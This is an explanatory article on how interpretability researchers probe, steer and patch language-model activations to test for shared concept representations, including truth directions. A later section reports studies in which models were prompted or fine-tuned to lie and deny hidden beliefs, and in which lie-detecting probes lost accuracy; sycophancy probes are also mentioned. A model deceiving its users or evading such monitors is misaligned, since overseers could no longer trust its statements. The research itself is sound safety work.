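# Shared concept representations in large language models: what probing and steering experiments show

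## What would it mean for a language model to have a shared space of concepts?

A shared concept representation is a pattern of internal activity in a neural network that stands for one idea, such as "opposite" or "France", whether the idea comes up in English or Chinese, in an open question or a multiple-choice quiz. A model would have a shared space of concepts if many ideas had such representations, all in one common format. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, look for these patterns in large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They record the numbers inside a model while it processes text, and they also change some of those numbers partway through to see how the output changes.

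To tell whether a language model has a shared space of concepts, we need both measurements and a definition of "shared", which can mean at least four different things. We first explain where in a model a concept could be and what researchers can do to it there.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Almost all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass these lists through a stack of layers (OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96). Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the list at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

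Each layer computes something from the list it receives and adds the result to that list rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any point it equals the token's initial list plus the output of every layer so far. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. An early layer can add information that a much later layer uses, and it stays there unless a layer in between deletes it. This makes the residual stream the natural place to look for concepts.

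The list of numbers at one position and one layer is called an activation. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and a direction is a line through that space. Researchers care more about directions than single entries because the residual stream has no "privileged basis", as Elhage and colleagues put it. If you rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave exactly the same, but the numbers in every entry would be different. The 1,507th entry therefore need not mean anything, whereas the rotation preserves what a direction represents because the direction rotates with the rest of the space.

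To compare two vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product (found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results), and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

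### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is that a language model represents each concept as a direction in its activation space (*Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey). In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) give a version in which every concept $C_i$ has a vector $c_i$, and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present, $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$.

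The idea is older than transformers. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the word vectors from a small recurrent language model trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. They found that pairs of words in the same relation differed by roughly the same vector, so the step from "apple" to "apples" was close to the step from "car" to "cars". Similarly, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". To solve "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed $x_b - x_a + x_c$ and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the result. On 8,000 grammatical analogies, their best vectors got 39.6% right, while guessing gets a small fraction of a percent.

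Early scores of this kind may be somewhat inflated. Zhang and McCoy point out that the original tests excluded the question's own words as possible answers. If the step from "man" to "woman" is short, then "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is still close to "king", and excluding "king" makes "queen" a more likely answer. They kept the inputs as candidates and still found 99.2% accuracy, though in small networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of numbers.

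In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue that training leads models to represent concepts as directions because of the next-token prediction objective and the kind of solution that gradient descent (the standard training procedure) tends to find. Their argument relies on a simplified mathematical model of text, in which these two factors are enough to produce directions. They confirmed some of the theory's predictions on LLaMA-2, which gives the simplification some support.

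A plain sum also loses the order of its items. The sequences 2, 1, 7 and 7, 1, 2 contain the same three numbers, so if each number had one fixed vector, the two sums would be identical. Yet Zhang and McCoy could easily train a network to tell the sequences apart. A model must therefore represent which item fills which slot as well as which items are present. We need experiments to find out how far the hypothesis holds and how a model could fit more concepts than it has dimensions.

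### Reading and editing an activation

Suppose a model had activations of only three numbers, with all values invented for this example. Let the vector for "France" be $v_F = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the vector for "Italy" be $v_I = (0.8, -0.6, 0)$. Both have length 1, and they are orthogonal. The third entry of an activation is positive for English prompts and negative for French ones. While the model processes an English sentence about Paris, its activation is $h = (3, 4, 2)$.

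We measure how much of a concept is in an activation by taking the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction. For France this is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and for Italy it is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0, so the activation has a large France component and no Italy component. We can then edit the activation in four ways.

| Operation | What happens to $h$ | New activation | France | Italy | Language |
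|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | (3, 4, 2) | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Steering towards Italy, α = 3 | $h + \alpha v_I$ | (5.4, 2.2, 2) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Ablation of France | $h - (h \cdot v_F)\,v_F$ | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Swap of France and Italy | the two amounts change places | (4, −3, 2) | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Patch from a French sentence about Rome | the other run's activation replaces $h$ | (3.2, −2.4, −2) | 0 | 4 | −2 |

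Steering adds a concept vector, multiplied by a chosen strength α, to the model's activation. If the text is about Paris, adding the vector for another country leaves the France component in place, so the activation now contains both countries, which may never happen on ordinary text about Paris. Ablation, also known as projecting a direction out, removes the activation's component along one direction and keeps the rest. (Ablation can also mean the cruder method of replacing a whole activation with zeros or with its average.) A swap removes one concept's component and adds another's. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a swap on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it, and it answered "Soccer". When they replaced the Soccer component with a Rugby component at every token position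 and left the rest of each activation unchanged, it answered "Rugby".

Real concept vectors are seldom exactly orthogonal, so the dot product with one concept's vector can partly measure another concept. Suppose the Italy vector in the example were (1, 0, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with France. The dot product of $h$ with Italy would then be 3, even though the sentence is the same, because the Italy and France vectors overlap. The swap in the Claude experiment avoids this error by solving for both amounts together, which here gives the correct values of 5 for France and 0 for Italy. Another option is to read Italy with a vector that ignores France, (1, −0.75, 0), but the vector to add when writing Italy into the activation is still (1, 0, 0). More generally, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the weights of a probe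 (a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations) and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, even though both are lists of the same length, and that treating one as the other requires an extra assumption about the geometry of the space.

Activation patching is the only edit in the table that needs no concept vector. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and save the model's activations on the first. They then run the model on the second, overwrite the activation at one place with the saved one, and check whether the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", repeating this for other places. The patch carries over everything that differs between the prompts. In the last row of the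 table, for example, it changed the language as well as the country. The choice of prompts therefore determines what the experiment can find. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" into "The Colosseum is in" would show where the model represents the prompt's language, because the landmark is the same in both.

The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from a clean run, where the model gets the answer right, into a corrupted run, where it does not, tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain the answer. The two tests can give different results. If the answer requires two components to be right, fixing only one in the corrupted run does not restore the answer, but corrupting either one in the clean run breaks it. If either component is enough by itself, fixing one restores the answer, but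 corrupting only one has no effect.

### Shared between what and what?

If a model shared a concept across languages, it would use the same vector for "opposite" when an English prompt asks for the antonym of "small" and when a French prompt asks for the *contraire* of *petit*. Some other part of the activation would determine the language of the answer.

A language model might share a concept across task formats. A user can ask for an opposite by listing examples (hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?) or by giving four lettered options. The relation between the words is the same in both formats, but the prompts look very different, and the model has to produce a word in the first and a letter in the second.

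Different computations in a model can also share a representation. The parts that produce France's capital, language and currency could all read the same France vector, or each could have its own copy. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the reason to expect a single vector: a common format lets a model write an intermediate result once for many later processes to use. A model could do this within English and still have an unrelated set of vectors for Chinese, so sharing across computations does not imply sharing across languages.

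Finally, separately trained models might arrive at the same representations. Because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, two models will never match entry by entry, and Yao and colleagues argue that anyone making such a claim must first specify which differences count as mere changes of coordinates. The angles between concepts must agree if only rotations and a uniform change of scale count, but they can differ if any invertible linear map counts. If France and Italy are orthogonal in one model and have a cosine similarity of 0.6 in another, as in the two versions of the example above, the models have the same representation only by the second, looser standard.

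### Four claims about one concept

In Yascha Mounk's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, David Bau, who studies the internal mechanisms of neural networks at Northeastern University, reduced much of the field to two questions: what information is in a network's internal activity, and what does the network use it for? Experiments on shared concepts have to support claims about both, as well as a claim that the representations are the same and a claim that the model understands the concept. The concept "opposite" shows how one of these four claims can be true without the others.

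"Opposite" is decodable if a probe can detect from a model's activations that the prompt calls for an antonym rather than, say, a synonym. Decodability describes what an outside observer can extract, so the model could still have one direction for opposites in open questions and a quite different one in multiple-choice questions, with a separate probe succeeding on each. The blog Astral Codex Ten raises the same worry about cats, which a model might represent in one direction as animals, another as pets and a third as a metaphor.

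A representation is invariant if it stays the same when the language, format or task changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this for antonyms and six other relations in four open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They built vectors from the attention heads that contributed most to producing correct answers. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice prompts. Vectors from a different set of heads, however, grouped by relation across formats.

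A model may not depend on an invariant representation. It causally uses "opposite" if its own computation depends on that representation in ordinary operation, which researchers usually test by patching. Opiełka and colleagues corrupted the antonym prompt so that its examples no longer showed any relation (house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?), then inserted activations from the intact prompt one head at a time to see which heads restored the answer "dirty". Almost none of these were the heads with the invariant representation. So a model can apparently hold a format-independent representation of "opposite" while getting its answers mainly using other mechanisms. However, Heimersheim and Nanda argue that restoring single components in a corrupted run misses those that work only in combination, so the invariant heads may contribute more than this test detects.

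These results also show that evidence for a later claim in the list does not establish the earlier ones, because the vectors had a causal effect on the answers but were not invariant.

Even strong evidence for a shared "opposite" vector would not show that a model understands opposites. Suppose one vector served every language and format, ablating it destroyed the model's ability to give antonyms, and replacing it with a "synonym" vector changed the model's answer for "hot" from "cold" to "warm". The vector might still only switch on a large table of memorised word pairs. A model that relied on such a table might always answer "cold" for "hot" but fail to work out that the opposite of a word's opposite is the word itself, or that "seven" has no opposite. Testing for these abilities would distinguish a lookup table from something more general. Whether passing all such tests would amount to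 understanding is partly a philosophical question, which patching experiments alone cannot answer.

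## How do researchers locate a concept, and what does a successful probe show?

Researchers need a vector for a concept before they can steer, ablate or swap it. They usually get one by subtracting average activations or by training a linear probe or sparse autoencoder. Other methods include the J-lens, the recursive feature machine (an algorithm that ranks directions by how much its predictions depend on them) and building vectors from the outputs of attention heads. Any of these methods can produce a vector that measures something other than the intended concept.

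### Obtaining a concept vector

The simplest method is the difference of means. Researchers run the model on two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without, and save the activation at the same layer and position for each text. They average each set and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Researchers can compute a concept vector by subtracting the model's average activation on one set of texts from its average on another. This needs a label for every text but no training. The vector contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of activations. If the true statements in a dataset tend to be longer than the false ones, a "truth" vector from that dataset partly measures length.

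A linear probe uses the same labels to learn one weight for each entry of the activation, usually written as the vector $w$. Logistic regression fits these weights so that $\sigma(w \cdot h)$ is close to 1 for texts with the concept and close to 0 for the others, where $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Like the difference of means, the probe can exploit the length of the statements. A problem specific to the probe is that the weights that best detect a concept may not point along it, as with the overlapping France and Italy vectors.

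*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) illustrates the problem with hypothetical data. The following version uses invented activations of two numbers each. Suppose a model represents truth along the direction (1, 0), with an amount of 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. It also represents whether a statement is about Europe along (0.6, 0.8), with an amount of 2 for statements about Europe and −2 for others.

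| Statement | Activation | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, Europe | (2.2, 1.6) | 2.2 | 1 |
| True, elsewhere | (−0.2, −1.6) | −0.2 | 1 |
| False, Europe | (0.2, 1.6) | 0.2 | −1 |
| False, elsewhere | (−2.2, −1.6) | −2.2 | −1 |

The difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly the model's truth direction, but the sign of an activation's dot product with it gives the wrong answer for two of the four statements. Logistic regression would find something like (1, −0.75), which is unaffected by the Europe feature and classifies all four correctly, but it would be the wrong vector to add when steering. Marks and Tegmark therefore keep the difference of means, $\theta$, as the concept vector and correct for overlapping features only when they classify, by computing $\sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of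 the activations around their class means.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, only a large number of activations. It is a small network that converts an activation $h$ into a long list $z$ of feature amounts, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a sum of feature vectors multiplied by those amounts. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) gives the usual training objective, which in our notation is

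$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. The second is the sum of the sizes of the feature amounts, multiplied by $\lambda$. For example, the autoencoder could rebuild the activation (3, 4) perfectly from two features, (1, 0) in the amount 3 and (0, 1) in the amount 4, which would make the second term 7λ. A single feature (0.6, 0.8) in the amount 5 would also rebuild it perfectly, but the second term would be only 5λ, so training favours the single feature.

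Researchers name a feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most. The name may be wrong, too broad or too narrow. The penalty can also merge concepts. If (1, 0) were "France" and (0, 1) were "capital city", and the training texts mostly mentioned the two together, one France-and-capital feature would still incur a smaller penalty than two separate ones.

### Control tasks and selectivity

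If a probe predicts a concept with 97% accuracy, the model may represent the concept, or the probe may have learned to infer it from other information in the activation, such as the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much a probe can learn on its own. They studied probes that assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard.

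Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. If "run" gets tag 17, the right answer is 17 in both "a long run" and "they run". Nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to represent these arbitrary tags, which the researchers made up later, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

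| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's extra 0.1 points on the real task are almost no evidence about ELMo, because the same network can memorise nearly any list. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a network with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on real grammar and 93.0% on the random version. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

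Low selectivity means only that we cannot tell where a probe's accuracy came from, and the concept may still be present (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Other researchers dispute the comparison with control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these tasks are little like language: they always give "love" the same tag, though it can be a noun or a verb, so the best possible control probe simply memorises the tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other tests had ranked it as the most selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, so a probe that memorises scores worse because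 its encoding is longer.

Researchers still use control tasks, but they now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed in a patching experiment. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early an activation came. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes had a higher AUROC than their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

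### Are sparse-autoencoder features better to probe?

A probe with few weights has little capacity to memorise, which is one reason to train probes on sparse-autoencoder features instead of raw activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual method: choose the 1, 20 or 100 features whose activity shares the most information with the label, then fit a logistic regression on those alone. Some researchers also expected these probes to be more accurate because each feature is more likely to have a single meaning (*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, 2025).

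*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), the main comparison from that year, found no advantage from sparse-autoencoder probes when data was plentiful. It used Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, with up to 1,024 training examples per dataset and 16 or 128 features per probe. Performance fell slightly when the researchers added these probes to a collection of ordinary probing methods. They did not find this surprising, since an autoencoder's built-in assumptions add little when there are many balanced examples.

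Individual sparse-autoencoder features can also miss information that a linear probe finds. In a physics model studied in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single feature passed the researchers' tests for the same property. Unlike a single feature, a linear probe can add up weak evidence from the whole activation. A linear probe is therefore usually the better choice for detecting a concept when researchers already have labels. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label.

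### Could a classifier do it from the text alone?

Even a highly selective probe may be detecting particular words rather than the concept if those words correlate with the labels. Researchers can check for this by training a classifier on the text instead of the model's activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), whose probes detect unsafe prompts, describes one version, which fits the same logistic regression to word counts from each prompt, with rare words given more weight.

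A classifier that uses only word counts sometimes does nearly as well as the probe. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to detect sycophantic responses. On Gemma-3-12B, the word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, 0.01 to 0.03 below the probes. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.03 to 0.08. By contrast, in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-count classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than the activation probe on the evaluation datasets.

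When the two classifiers tie, the model might still represent the concept, but we can't determine this from the dataset because the words alone reveal the answer. We need texts whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries to test probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the targeted requirement in 79% of cases, against about 62% for three text-based baselines, including one that used sentence embeddings from another model. The probes identified all three requirements at once in 60% of cases, against 36–39% for the baselines.

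### Truth probes and the word "not"

Truth has been the main test case for probes, since a direction for truth might let us detect when a model is lying. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about five topics, such as animals and inventions, and the probes classified statements about a sixth topic fairly well. The probes therefore don't seem to rely on anything specific to one topic.

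Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes on LLaMA 30b and tested a different kind of transfer, from statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" to their negations. Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%, depending on the layer. They then trained new probes on a larger set that included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy on negated facts was still only 53–60%.

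A probe with no relevant information would get about half right, so scores well below 50% suggest that these probes were tracking something other than truth. It may have been something like "the earth, orbiting and the sun belong together", which coincides with truth until a statement is negated. Levinstein and Herrmann list many other properties that researchers could mistake for truth, such as "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". Better datasets can rule out some of these alternatives but not all, because researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and nearly all of those are also commonly believed or easy to verify.

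Training probes without labels did not help. Contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues, trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation so that its two probabilities add up to 1 and are far apart. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes met these requirements almost perfectly but were right only 50–57% of the time. In two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect negation, with an average output of at least 0.97 for plain statements and at most 0.04 for negated ones.

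Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets with these failures in mind. They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated or opposite versions. Probes transferred better when trained on both statements and their opposites, and better in the two larger models. Probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers classified statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'" with over 95% accuracy. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the 70B model they separated in a common direction.

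The researchers also checked whether the probes were detecting only how probable a text was. For statements that translate a Spanish word, the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.95. For negated versions the correlation was −0.89, because the model still assigns a high probability to "nose" after "'nariz' does not mean". Probes trained on likely and unlikely text with no factual content did worse than chance on some of the datasets where the correlation was negative, so truth probes must be detecting something besides probability.

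Finally, Marks and Tegmark added the probe directions to the model's activations while it labelled statements TRUE or FALSE. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels a false statement TRUE as confidently as it does a true one, or the reverse). With probes trained on cities, the 13B model gave the following results.

| Vector | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
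| Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The two probes classified the test statements about equally well, so accuracy was a poor guide to which vector would change the model's answer. This matches the invented Europe example, although in the 70B model the two vectors had similar effects. The difference-of-means vector from likely and unlikely text also scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model, even though it was a poor truth classifier. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements they edited. A vector can therefore change whether a model labels a statement true without representing truth itself.

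### What later tests of truth probes found

Two 2025 papers drew different conclusions about how robust truth directions are. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that the failure on negation was due more to the language models than to the probes, and tested Llama models from 7B to 70B. It found that truth directions transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to question-answering benchmarks, according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026). *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that truth representations degraded after superficial changes to how a statement was presented, across several probing methods and model families. These representations were no more robust when the model usually answered correctly.

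Part of the disagreement comes from which layers researchers probe. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." By layer 4 of 32, these probes were nearly perfect. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they scored the false sentence higher in almost every true-false pair. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers handled negation well. A researcher who tested only layer 7 would therefore conclude that the model has no general truth direction, while one who tested only the middle layers would conclude that it does. Layer choice cannot fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they probed layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model. Their probes were also small neural networks rather than linear probes, which may have contributed.

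Even at the best layers, probes trained on simpler statements could fail on harder ones. A probe trained on five-city statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund," reached an AUROC of 0.82, so their truth is decodable. A probe trained on the two-city version reached only 0.57 on the five-city statements. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the new truth direction was nearly orthogonal to the old one, though the instruction improved some transfer between tasks, such as from arithmetic to facts. They tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may have more general truth directions.

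The kind of truth may also matter. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) built a dataset of definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, which includes both "A triangle has three sides" and "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". According to Poulis and colleagues, the paper proposes that models have truth directions of varying generality, including directions that work for only some of these kinds of truth.

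The largest test so far concerns lying, which is somewhat different because a detector must determine whether the model believes what it is saying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The detectors included a linear probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) and a new probe that reads the activation where the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?" When a prompt told the models to lie about trivia, both probes worked better on more capable models.

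The probes did much worse on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to have hidden beliefs or habits and deny them. One version treated the user as female, using feminine forms when translating into French, but claimed not to know the user's gender. The older probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, close to chance. The new probe's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they could still partly separate lies from honest answers, but the thresholds for classifying an answer as a lie were probably no longer suitable.

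These failures seem to have different causes. The older probe did badly on the gender secret even when the model was prompted, rather than fine-tuned, to keep it, so the probe probably does not detect that kind of lie. The new probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, so fine-tuning is the more likely cause of its decline.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate, but Cooney and colleagues found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them believed anything different from what they said. If a model has come to believe its false statement, or repeats it automatically, a probe that detects no lie may be right.

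### Decodable but unused

A probe can pass all of these tests even if the model does nothing with the information the probe reads. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to having an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. You could make excellent forecasts by reversing his tips, but those forecasts would not be his beliefs, because he would keep trading on his own bad ones.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property on the last layer of BERT, a 2018 model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They removed the directions the probe used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words. Removing any directions can make predictions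 worse, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
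| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found no correlation, across the properties they tested, between a probe's accuracy on a property and how much BERT relied on it to predict words. Probes could identify where phrases start and end far better than chance, but BERT predicted words slightly better after this information was removed. Removing part-of-speech information made its predictions much worse, far more so than removing random directions did.

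In this experiment, BERT's input included the words it was predicting, whereas in training those words are hidden. With the words hidden, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered word prediction accuracy from 57.7% to between 56 and 57%, while removing random directions left it above 57%, so BERT may use phrase boundaries a little. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that earlier layers could have already used the phrase boundaries, so the last layer no longer needs them.

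The original removal method has proved less reliable than the argument behind it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the approach on three tasks and found that in two of them the original method did less damage than removing random directions. By Elazar and colleagues' standard, that result would not be evidence that the model uses the property. Two more precise methods did not have this problem. One of them, mean projection, removes only the directions between the class averages. For a property with two labels, such as whether a word starts a phrase, that is a single direction, the difference of means, whereas the original method removed 36.

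## Is a concept a single direction?

Most methods for locating a concept return a single vector, even if the model represents the concept in some other way. To test whether one direction is enough, we need a falsifiable version of the linear representation hypothesis.

### A precise version of the hypothesis

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for gender. The hypothesis is that the vectors the model uses to score output words differ in the same direction for every pair, that a linear probe can predict from an activation which member of a pair the model is about to produce, and that adding a suitable vector to an activation changes the gender of the next word without changing, say, its language.

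Park and colleagues connect these claims through an inner product, which is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. Lengths and angles depend on this rule, and so does cosine similarity:

$$\cos_M(a, b) = \frac{a^\top M b}{\sqrt{a^\top M a}\,\sqrt{b^\top M b}}$$

If $M$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary cosine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output vectors for "queen" and "king" differ by (2, 1), and those for a French word and its English translation differ by (2, −1). The ordinary cosine of these differences is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, so gender and language seem to overlap. If $M$ is instead diagonal with entries ¼ and 1, the numerator becomes ¼ × 4 − 1 = 0, so the two concepts are orthogonal.

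The model's predictions don't determine which value is right. A word's score is the dot product of its output vector with the final activation. If you halved the first entry of every output vector and doubled the first entry of every final activation, all the scores would stay the same, but the two differences would become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are orthogonal under the ordinary dot product.

Park and colleagues chose an inner product that makes concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. They estimated its matrix $M$ as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the output vectors for the whole vocabulary. The $M$ in the example would be correct if those vectors had a variance of 4 in the first entry and 1 in the second, with no correlation. In LLaMA-2, most of the independent concepts they tested were nearly orthogonal under this inner product.

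The cosine between two directions depends on the choice of inner product, so a cosine near zero is weaker evidence of separate representations than it looks. Whether a probe trained in one setting works in another doesn't depend on that choice, so transfer is usually the safer test.

### Circles, categories and curves

The days of the week don't fit naturally on a line, because Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models represent the days of the week as points around one circle and the months of the year as points around another.

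If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the step from one day to the next is a rotation rather than a fixed vector. With Monday at (1, 0), the step from Monday to Tuesday is about (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is about (0, −0.87). These steps point in nearly opposite directions, so adding one fixed vector, as in turning "king" into "queen", would fail here.

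To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. They replaced only the part of an activation in the plane of the circle with the corresponding part for a different day. In the earlier layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation, which is good evidence that the models use the circle for this kind of arithmetic. No single direction represents the day of the week, although a linear probe for "Tuesday" could still succeed because Tuesday's point lies in its own direction from the centre. Steering far enough towards Tuesday would take the activation off the circle.

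Some concepts contain others, as "animal" contains "mammal". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), by Park, Choe and two co-authors, proposes that a model represents "mammal" as the vector for "animal" plus a second vector orthogonal to it. The vectors for three sibling categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, would form the corners of a triangle. These predictions held for more than 900 categories in Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. However, the orthogonality may be weak evidence for this account. The average vector for a random half of all animal words would differ slightly from the average for all of them, and in a space with thousands of dimensions that difference would almost certainly be nearly orthogonal to the overall average too.

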